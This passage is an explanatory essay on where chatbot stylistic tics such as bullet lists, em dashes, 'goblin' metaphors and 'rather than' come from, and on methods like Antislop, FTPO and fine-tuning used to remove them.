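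Readers may learn less from a bulleted answer even if the model reasoned just as well. Many current models work through a problem at length before they write the answer, so a model may work out that the budget cut was the main cause and then leave this out of the list. An older model that wrote its answer straight away couldn't work this out first. It could finish each bullet without deciding how that point related to the others, whereas a sentence with "because" would have required it to state a causal link.

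To separate the two effects, an experimenter could have a model explain a set of events whose causes are known, once in bullets and once in prose. Experts would check whether each version stated how the events were related, including the main cause. Other readers would see one version and answer a practical question, such as which problem to fix first. If both versions included the relationships but readers of the bullets still chose badly, the layout would be the problem. The problem would be what the model wrote if the bullets left the relationships out.

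### When a list is the better answer

Much of what people ask chatbots for contains no argument that a list could leave out. Someone installing a printer needs to know what to do next, and numbered steps make it easy to find the right place again after looking away from the screen. A packing list would be harder to use as a paragraph. Readers of reference material often want only one item, and a list helps them skip the rest. A list also lets the user reply "tell me more about the third one".

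Even Shaw, Brown and Bromiley saw why companies liked bullet outlines. In a passage Wright quotes in *Against bullet points*, they call the format economical and note that presenters can move and revise the points during a meeting. People who use a chatbot to plan something may want the same freedom. Someone who asks for ten party ideas, for example, doesn't want the chatbot to decide which one matters most.

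The preference in the experiments may therefore be reasonable. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they have some idea of what would help them. If they choose a list because they can find what they need in it faster, a reward model that learns to score lists higher is accurately reflecting what they find useful.

A reward model can still learn to favor lists where they don't fit. Suppose that 80% of the questions in the preference data are requests for steps, options or facts, and that lists are the better format for those. The simplest pattern for the model to learn is that lists are good, and this will be right most of the time. The chatbot then also uses lists for the other 20%, such as questions about why a pool closed or whether to leave a job. Judges may not correct this, because a tidy list looks helpful in a quick comparison and the missing connections between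 its points become a problem only when somebody tries to act on the answer.

A list is also sometimes more honest than a paragraph. If nobody knows why the pump failed, a chatbot that has to write a flowing paragraph may add a "because" that it has no evidence for. In that case it can justify stating only four separate facts, and it should add that nobody yet knows how they are connected.

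## Why some models use so many em dashes

An em dash, like a list, lets a writer put two ideas side by side without saying how they are related. Fiona Green, who teaches English at Cambridge, complains in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* that some prose writers use it to avoid deciding how the ideas are connected. A list can also help someone find the next step or compare options, but a dash can't, so the appeal of a convenient layout doesn't explain why some chatbots use so many dashes.

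There are four main explanations. Developers may have added older books, which are full of dashes, to the training data. Models may have learned from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, then used them the same way in ordinary prose. Raters may reward the dash because it makes writing look educated. Or a company may have tuned its chatbot to use more dashes because users liked them.

If old books or Markdown were enough to explain the frequent em dashes, base models would already use many of them, and companies that train on similar text would get similar rates. If raters or deliberate tuning set the rate, it could differ greatly between companies and change suddenly between releases.

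### Older books

In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke first rejects some simpler explanations. If models were just copying the dashes in English text, they would use them about as often as people do, and nobody would have noticed. He also doubts that models prefer dashes because the sentence can then either continue the same point or start a new one. He argues that other punctuation is just as flexible, and that GPT-3.5 didn't overuse dashes although it also wrote one token at a time. In many of the sentences where chatbots use a dash, a comma would be just as short, which weakens the theory that they use dashes to save tokens.

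Others blame automatic typography, such as the blogging site Medium turning two typed hyphens into an em dash. This could explain why a model prints a dash where a person would type hyphens, but not why it interrupts its sentences so often. Typing habits also affect comparisons with people. Most keyboards have no em dash key, as Czuma points out, so a person needs a shortcut or autocorrect, while a model produces the character as easily as a comma.

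Goedecke also tested whether the dashes could come from annotators' English. He found 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian text, while a study of punctuation in English generally had found between 2.5 and 2.75. The real gap is probably smaller, because web pages have fewer dashes than edited books. Pew Research Center found only 0.4 to 0.6 per 1,000 words on English web pages from 2023 and early 2024. The Nigerian text had fewer dashes than even those pages, so the dialect hypothesis explains the dash even less well than it explains "delve".

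Goedecke's own explanation is that newer models were trained on more old books. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, used few dashes. GPT-4o used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used more still. In between, AI companies began scanning printed books to get more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. It bought millions of books, cut off the bindings and digitised the pages, according to 99% Invisible. Goedecke supposes that OpenAI did something similar, and that the scanned books were older on average than the pirated ones already in the training data. Dash use in English peaked around 1860, so older books would have added more dashes.

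The main problem with this explanation is that the effect is too small. At the 1860 peak, English had about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, only 30% to 40% more than it has now. A model that copied only books from that year would use about a third as many as GPT-4.1, which used 10.62 per 1,000 words in Freeburg's experiment. According to 99% Invisible, *Moby-Dick* has about 8 per 1,000 words and *Jane Eyre* about 11, but chatbots aren't trained mostly on novels like these.

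The timing also makes it harder to attribute GPT-4o's em dashes to scanned books. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model's training data originally ended in November 2023, three months before Anthropic began scanning. OpenAI could have added old books after that date, since the cutoff refers only to the newest material. But if scanned books are the cause, OpenAI probably started scanning before Anthropic did.

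Goedecke told 99% Invisible that his account was "pure speculation". He doesn't know whether OpenAI scanned books or, if it did, when it began. He also wonders why the rest of the models' prose doesn't sound like *Moby-Dick* if they learned their punctuation from nineteenth-century books.

### Markdown without the formatting

Freeburg proposes that the em dashes in a model's plain prose are left over from Markdown. Markdown uses a hyphen to mark a list item and a row of hyphens to draw a line between sections. It doesn't use em dashes, but Freeburg argues that a model trained on Markdown text learns to associate all dashes with boundaries between ideas. When a user asks for prose without formatting, the model drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation and the request doesn't seem to cover them. Post-training strengthens or weakens the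 habit.

To test this, Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies in February and March 2026 for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote the essays once without restrictions and once with an instruction to write "flowing prose paragraphs" without Markdown, which produced about 240,000 words in total. The figures below are per 1,000 words, and "Markdown" is the number of headings, list items and bold phrases in the unrestricted essays.

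| Model | Markdown | Em dashes, no restriction | Em dashes, Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0 |
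| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate was more than three times that average but below the highest rate among the essays.

The study is a single-author preprint, and ten short essays give only a rough estimate of a model's rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on just three topics. When Freeburg reran four of the models without restrictions, GPT-4.1 used 11.51 dashes per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used 0.75, about half its earlier rate. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the small ones may not be.

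Freeburg's main evidence is that the instruction to avoid Markdown removed all of GPT-4.1's headings and bullets but only 14% of its dashes. However, every other explanation predicts the same result. If GPT-4.1 learned to use dashes from novels, or from raters who found them elegant, we would still expect it to use them when told to avoid Markdown.

Five models used far fewer dashes when told not to use Markdown, which is better evidence that the two are linked. The instruction didn't mention dashes, but Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer, and Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each used at least about 80% fewer. These results fit Freeburg's idea that models treat dashes and formatting as related. The claim that a ban on Markdown leaves dashes in place fits only the other five models that used dashes, which used about a third fewer at most.

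The fall could also have other causes. The words "flowing prose" may have discouraged em dashes because they interrupt sentences. But Opus's figure also fell to 0.19 in the second run, where Freeburg describes the instruction as a ban on formatting only. Opus might instead have switched to shorter dashes or double hyphens, which the count would have missed. Freeburg reports checking for such substitutes only in Llama's essays.

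If dashes come from Markdown, models that use more Markdown should generally use more dashes. In the table, the correlation between the two is about 0.57 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With twelve models, that is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and several of the models are closely related, which weakens the evidence further. There are also big exceptions. Opus 4.6 had the second-highest dash rate but used little Markdown. GPT-4o mini used nearly as much Markdown as GPT-4.1 but fewer than half as many dashes. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the dashes came from Markdown, because raters who like tidy answers could reward both.

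### Four dashes in a base model

Freeburg's account also requires models to tend towards em dashes before post-training. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek hadn't released base versions that Freeburg could use, so the only comparison is between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the Instruct model used none in 9,241 words.

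Freeburg calls the four dashes evidence of a latent tendency, but all four could have come from one essay. Even if the rate is accurate, it is about the same as Pew's figure for ordinary web pages. A model that copied the web would produce it, so the rate is not evidence that the model learned anything special from Markdown. In the one model family where Freeburg could observe the effect of post-training, it removed the dashes instead of adding more.

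Freeburg acknowledges that the account is difficult to refute. Post-training could have amplified the tendency in a chatbot that uses many dashes and suppressed it in one that uses few. A better test would be to train a model on text with almost no Markdown, such as books or transcripts of speech. Freeburg predicts that its base version would use few dashes. If the books were from the nineteenth century, Goedecke's account implies that it would use many, so one experiment could test both accounts.

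### Why the rate differs between companies

The twelve models probably all learned from similar web text, yet their rates ranged from zero to more than 10 em dashes per 1,000 words. OpenAI's models differed almost as much. GPT-4.1 used more than twice as many as GPT-4o and about seven times as many as GPT-5.4. The mix of books and web pages in the training data seems unlikely to have changed enough to cause both the rise and the fall, so post-training must largely determine the rate.

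That conclusion depends on an assumption about the companies' training data, which most of them keep secret. It also doesn't identify which part of post-training is responsible. Freeburg often writes "RLHF" as shorthand but recognises that companies also differ in their example answers, tokenisation and the hidden instructions they give their chatbots.

Models also differ in how they space the dash. Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* finds that Claude Sonnet tends strongly to put a space on each side, while OpenAI's models traditionally left none. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, switches between several kinds of dash. Raters are unlikely to choose an answer for its spacing, so a model may pick up details like these by imitating example answers.

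In the theory of preference training, the corpus and the raters could both contribute to a model's use of dashes. If we assume that each sentence has 20 words and at most one dash, Llama's base model used a dash in about 1% of its sentences and GPT-4.1 in about 21%. At β = 0.1, preference training would produce an increase of that size if raters preferred a sentence with a dash to the same sentence without it about 58% of the time. If older books had raised the starting rate by 30%, to 1.3%, the same preference would take it to about 26%. Most of the increase would still come from the preference.

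GPT-4.1's starting rate is unknown, but it may have been higher than Llama's, because web pages filtered for quality seem to contain more em dashes. The McGill Office for Science and Society counted 1.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in OpenWebText, a collection designed to resemble the text used to train language models. That is about three times the rate in Pew's sample of web pages, but far below GPT-4.1's.

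### What raters and users might like about dashes

Raters might reward the dash as a mark of educated prose because of its literary reputation. Freeburg thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because semicolons and subordinate clauses also have prestige but don't persist as dashes do when formatting is banned. However, Freeburg's experiments didn't count either of them, and there's no reason a ban on headings would make a model drop them. A better objection is that the chatbots used few semicolons in their versions of *The Economist*'s articles.

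Goedecke suggests that raters may like dashes because they sound conversational. If so, chatbots should use them most in casual replies. If raters instead like dashes as a mark of education, they should be more common in essays and reports. Some evidence favours the conversational explanation. Claude Opus 5 used about five times as many dashes in conversations on Arena as in Graphite's articles, although the two collections differ in other ways. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.1* (2025) includes a casual sample reply that comforts someone who has spilled coffee before a meeting and begins "Hey — no, they didn't".

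Researchers could test whether raters prefer em dashes by asking them to compare pairs of answers, some formal and some casual, that differ only in punctuation. Neither Freeburg nor Goedecke ran such a test, so the predicted preference remains unconfirmed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", according to 99% Invisible's transcript. He said that OpenAI has a team that works out the model's personality. He thought there were now too many em dashes and that OpenAI should fix it. Metacast's *#599* (2025) and TheTVDB's *Sam Altman* (2025) both date the episode to 23 July 2025.

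Altman is in a position to know, and his explanation fits the sharp changes between OpenAI's models. But he was answering briefly in a casual interview, and he didn't say which model he meant, how OpenAI had learned what users liked or how it had added the dashes. "Added more" also implies that the model already used some, so his remark doesn't explain why it used them in the first place.

OpenAI may have added em dashes unintentionally. In August 2024, it released an update to GPT-4o that users had tended to prefer in experiments. It wrote in its release notes that it would like to say exactly how the answers differed but was still working out how to measure such changes. If the preferred version happened to use more dashes, OpenAI could have added them just by choosing that version. The notes do mention other style changes, with more emojis in January 2025 and fewer emojis and less Markdown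 that March, but they don't mention em dashes.

Altman's explanation also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and DeepSeek may have found that their users or raters liked dashes too, or their models may have learned to use them from text written by ChatGPT. Goedecke is sure that recent models get some of their dashes from older chatbots' text, but he doubts that this explains why the Chinese models use them.

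### Telling a chatbot to stop

Many users asked ChatGPT to stop using em dashes, but it kept using them. Freeburg reproduced the problem in the second run, which added the instruction "Do not use em dashes" to the ban on Markdown.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
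| Em dashes forbidden too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

Even when Freeburg banned dashes, GPT-4.1 used more of them than the average human essay in the sample. The ban worked less well in 5,000-word essays, where it cut GPT-4.1's rate from 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words to 6.97. In the shorter essays, it removed two thirds of GPT-4.1's dashes and all of Claude's, so the McGill Office for Science and Society overstates the result when it describes dashes as almost entirely resistant to instructions.

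Freeburg concludes that a "structural impulse" in GPT-4.1 overrides the instruction. A simpler possibility is that the instruction made a dash less likely at each point without making it impossible. A model has only a few opportunities to add a heading to an essay, but it could put a dash in almost any sentence, so even a small probability produces several dashes per page. To tell these explanations apart, Freeburg could also forbid semicolons or the word "however". If GPT-4.1 broke those rules about as often, its continued use of dashes would have little to do with Markdown.

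When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it said the new models were better at following custom instructions, the standing requests that a user saves in ChatGPT's settings. *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an article about the release by OpenAI executive Simo, gives em dashes as an example of something ChatGPT might previously have kept using after a user told it not to. On 14 November, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if custom instructions forbid em dashes. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warns that a request typed into the conversation may not work as reliably.

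OpenAI was more cautious than Altman, claiming only that ChatGPT was now "better at" avoiding the dash when custom instructions ruled it out, in a statement quoted in Heise's *Sam Altman*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using dashes despite the instruction. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write a public apology for ruining the em dash, and the apology contained an em dash.

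The change didn't reduce dashes for people who hadn't asked ChatGPT to avoid them. Gizmodo took this as a sign that OpenAI still didn't know why ChatGPT used so many and couldn't fix the problem for everyone, though an improvement in following instructions is little evidence of where a habit came from. Dashes soon became less common by default too. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 was using fewer than half as many as the human essayists without being asked to avoid them. Freeburg gave it no hidden instructions about style, so the low rate probably came from its training.

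OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.4 don't mention dashes. The company may have penalised dashes directly, or dashes may have declined as a side effect of training the model to use less formatting, since GPT-5.4's essays contained no Markdown either.

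## Tracing a tic to its reward and training it away

Altman's podcast remark explains little about why ChatGPT uses em dashes, but OpenAI investigated another of its tics much more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and which part of their training had rewarded them for it. It is the fullest account any developer has published of how a tic arose.

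### The goblin reward

The investigation began in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

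Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Many were in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The hidden instructions for Nerdy were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response without that personality.

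Those figures alone don't show that training was responsible, since a model told to be playful will probably use more whimsical metaphors anyway. Better evidence came from reinforcement learning records. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

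If the reward were neutral, those answers would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The number of datasets matters because 16 out of 21 and 160 out of 210 both come to 76.2%, but the second would be far stronger evidence. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the higher scores may have been for playfulness rather than the creatures. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions.

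The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without them. OpenAI therefore tracked the word during training, both with and without the instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The number of added mentions could still differ greatly. For example, if the word went from 1 in 1,000 Nerdy answers to 1 in 200, and from 1 in 100,000 other answers to 1 in 20,000, both rates would have risen fivefold.

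The theory of preference training doesn't predict this spread. In the formula for the optimal chatbot, each prompt has its own probabilities, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts wouldn't affect responses to other prompts. A real model uses the same internal weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the goblins

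OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without counting Nerdy responses.

OpenAI attributes the persistence of such a habit to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training, and developers put some of those answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on that data becomes even more likely to use the word, so any further reward reinforces a habit that is already stronger.

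Suppose a word appears in 1 in 10,000 answers and each generation's reward training triples that rate. If every new model started at the previous one's final rate, the word would appear in 27 in 10,000 answers after three generations. The KL penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it measures change only from the start of the latest round. In practice, fine-tuning data come from many sources, which would slow the growth.

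When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Retiring the personality had removed the instructions that led the model to mention goblins most, but "goblin" remained in the data OpenAI had already collected.

GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. The account doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the recycled answers. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures and published a command for users who wanted them back. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words.

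This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which released no training data, reward scores or absolute rates for others to check. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared, or explain why the reward favoured creatures. Even so, its account connects a specific reward to a specific word, which no outside study of ChatGPT has been able to do.

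The goblin investigation is weaker evidence about "delve". Goblins are conspicuous in an answer about software, and they were concentrated in a personality with its own reward. "Delve" spread through ordinary answers, so sorting them by personality might have revealed nothing. It also became common in 2023, when ChatGPT's training may have been quite different. But the central step would work for any word. OpenAI could take old answers to the same question, with and without "delve", and check which ones its reward models scored higher.

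### The same audit for "rather than"

Outsiders can audit public reward models, though they can't inspect OpenAI's. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* audits public models for the phrase "rather than", which became about seven times as common in papers on language technology between 2019 and 2026.

The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and made two other versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. Four Skywork reward models then scored all three versions as continuations of the preceding sentence.

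| Reward model | Original minus shortened version | Original minus same-length version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.13 |

All four scored the original higher, but the replacement clause produced more than half of the gain, so a large part of it came from having more text there. The remainder is still large by the standards of preference training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.26 means choosing the original about 56% of the time, and a gap of 1.13 means choosing it about 76% of the time. But with only one replacement per sentence, the test can't show whether the higher scores came from the contrast or from what the original clauses mentioned.

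Preference data gave a similar but weaker result. After allowing for length, answers containing "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen in two datasets rated by people, and 1.09 times the odds in one judged by GPT-4o. The phrase made no difference in a dataset judged by GPT-4. "Not only X but Y" was the only construction tested that raised the odds in all four datasets. If these preferences were typical of the ones behind commercial chatbots, that construction should have spread at least as fast as "rather than", but its rate in the papers rose by only about half.

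The researchers also looked for the training stage that adds the phrase, using the open model Tülu 3 8B. They had it write papers from titles and abstracts after each of three stages. "Rather than" appeared in 14 of 91 first drafts after supervised fine-tuning, 18 of 91 after DPO and 16 of 91 after further reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's judgments in Tülu's preference data had favored the phrase only slightly, and with so few uses the test could have missed a modest increase. But the result shows that ordinary post-training doesn't have to produce a habit as heavy as that of the newest commercial models.

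They suspect that a demand for honesty is partly responsible. A chatbot can seem careful by naming a strong claim and then declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". This can be tested with UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets, because its makers gave models a randomly chosen instruction for each answer. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered those of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the instructions were chosen at random, this is good evidence that they caused the changes. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training for honesty, and the models all date from 2023.

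### Removing phrases with Antislop

A developer can remove a tic without knowing its cause. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the phrases a model overuses, blocks them as the model writes and then trains the model to stop using them.

To find overused phrases, the researchers gave each model 2,000 creative writing prompts from Reddit and compared its stories with human writing. They divided the model's rate for each word, word pair and three-word sequence by the human rate. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name Elara about 85,500 times as often as people do, partly because people hardly ever use it. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", which leaves out small words like "against", was about 1,200 times as common as in human stories. Related models overused similar phrases, but the phrases differed between model families, so each model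 needs its own list.

Blocking a phrase is harder than it sounds because models write in tokens. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also bans every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and lets the model choose again:

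$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The setting $s$ runs from 0, which allows the phrase freely, to 1, which effectively forbids it. In between, the model can still use a banned word when nothing else fits. Suppose that "tapestry" is on the list, $s$ is 0.2 and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model starts to write "The art of tapestry", giving the last word a probability of 0.99. The penalty divides this by 100, to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005. The sampler rejects any token less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so it drops "mural" and keeps "tapestry".

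At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase from Gemma's stories. But going back so often slowed text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues therefore used the sampler's corrections as training data. Each time it goes back, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Their training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), adjusts the model at just that point in the text. It minimises a sum of three terms:

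$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}}$$

The preference term pushes the raw score of each alternative above that of the rejected token, and stops once the lead reaches a set margin. The target term allows small changes to these tokens' scores without penalty, but penalises larger ones. The last term keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. The penalties apply to raw scores rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 1. Making "Elara" less probable makes other tokens more probable, and a penalty on probabilities would resist that change too.

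The next table compares FTPO with DPO, trained on the same material, when the banned list contained 2,000 or 8,000 phrases.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of words | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 88.9% |
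| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 86.4% |

FTPO removed most of the phrases with little loss on any measure, while DPO made the stories considerably worse. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 1 prevented much of the damage but also removed fewer phrases. On Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO removed only 66% of the phrases because the researchers had to restrict the training to avoid damaging the model.

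The quality scores come from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, not from people. Both followed scoring guides, and GPT-5's focused on coherence, repetition and formatting. Such judges can detect when a model has started to ramble, so the difference between FTPO and DPO is probably real. They're less reliable at predicting whether readers would prefer the new stories, since language models have often scored chatbot prose above human prose that experts rated higher. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the ratings with human judges.

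### Turning down corrective contrast

A list of phrases works well for names and clichés, but "not X but Y" can contain almost any words. The Antislop sampler can detect it with a search pattern, and in one test it eliminated the construction in a small Qwen model. But many uses of the construction are legitimate, so Boggia aims for the human rate in each genre, which is about 14 per 10,000 words in speeches and 12 in argumentative essays. In small experiments in Italian, he measured how close several remedies came to those rates.

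The simplest remedy was a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. Across three sizes of Claude, it cut the average rate from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in essays. The two larger models stopped using the construction altogether, while the smallest, Haiku, only halved its use, so the averages look close to human writing even though no single model's rate was. If the three wrote similar amounts, Haiku's rate in speeches was still about 33.

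Boggia also trained adapters for an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user can attach to a model or remove. One adapter, trained with DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain sentences, learned to tell the two apart, yet the model's rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Another, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions from 797 pairs, cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

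DPO may have failed because of what it optimises. It widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected sentences, and earlier research that Paech and colleagues cite found that it can make both less likely. The probability then goes to other sentences, which may contain the same construction. But the successful adapter was also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

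Because the adapter is separate, its effect can be scaled up or down. Boggia tested the successful adapter at five strengths.

| Strength of the adapter | Speeches | Promotional texts | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

At 0.75, essays almost exactly matched the human rate, but speeches contained no corrective contrasts. No single setting suited both genres. The figures come from only two prompts per genre, with six texts for each, so the jump to 96.0 in promotional texts could be a real side effect or chance.

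Two other remedies needed no training. Generating six versions and keeping the one with the fewest corrective contrasts cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and having the model rewrite its draft affirmatively cut it to zero. Boggia didn't systematically check whether any of the remedies changed the meaning, which is a serious gap because a sentence like "the deadline is Thursday, not Friday" loses information if the model deletes the correction.

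### Fine-tuning on one author

Removing tics one at a time requires someone to list them first. Chakrabarty and colleagues removed many at once, without listing any, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the complete works of a single author.

Fine-tuning changed both groups' judgments of how well a passage captured the author's style even more than their judgments of its quality. Based on the odds ratios, trained writers chose the prompted model over the human imitator about 29% of the time, but chose the fine-tuned model about 74% of the time. For the other graduates, the figure rose from about 51% to 80%. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages as machine-written and none of the fine-tuned ones, and Pangram's results were similar. Clichés had explained part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable prose, but after fine-tuning they had no measurable effect on it.

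Fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had written made little difference. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

GPT-4o had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training, so supervised fine-tuning on human prose can override a chatbot's usual style at a late stage. But the experiment tested only literary passages of up to 450 words. A model that imitates Han Kang convincingly may have become worse at tasks the study didn't test, such as explaining a tax form.

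### Rewarding better prose

A developer who wants a general chatbot with fewer tics could change the reward instead. Researchers have recently proposed other ways to reward good writing besides the reward model trained on experts' edits.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains a reward model on how fully an answer meets a request. To get a worse answer for comparison, it removes some of the user's requirements and uses the response to the reduced request. If someone asks for a sad story of 300 words set in a lighthouse, the worse answer might be a sad story set anywhere. When the same model writes both answers, tics should be about equally common in each, so the comparison should teach the reward model neither to favour tics nor to penalise them. A chatbot trained with it could therefore keep all its tics while following instructions better.

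*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses style more directly. It aims to make AI research agents write more clearly for the people who work with them, using reinforcement learning with scoring guides aligned with human experts' judgements. If the experts object to empty contrasts, the guides can penalise writing that contains them.

However, the experts have to agree on what they dislike. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, describes a survey of 19 practitioners from fields including journalism, linguistics and philosophy. When pairs of people labelled texts as "slop" or not, their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to modestly better (Cohen's κ of −0.15 to 0.29). *SlopBench* avoids this problem by counting features such as repeated openings and overused constructions. But its ranking of models depends on the kind of writing and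 the weight given to each feature, so a developer who trained against one such score would be choosing which tics matter most.

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to improve style, but it also favoured mentions of goblins. Any new reward for prose could likewise favour some word that its designers never thought about. A sensible check before training would be to compare the reward's scores for answers with and without each unusually frequent word, as OpenAI eventually did for goblins.

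### What a successful removal proves

The FTPO result is the best evidence that training can remove a model's tics without losing much of its ability. FTPO removed more than 80% of the banned phrases from Gemma's writing, and the model still solved about as many maths problems as before. Its scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed with the longest list of banned phrases and fell by about three percentage points with the shortest.

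That conclusion may not extend to every repetitive phrase. Models that work through problems in writing often produce phrases like "wait, let me reconsider". Boggia points out that these words can make other lines of reasoning more likely, so they may help the model find a mistake, although models often correct themselves badly without outside information. A developer who banned the phrase as a tic might make the model less accurate.

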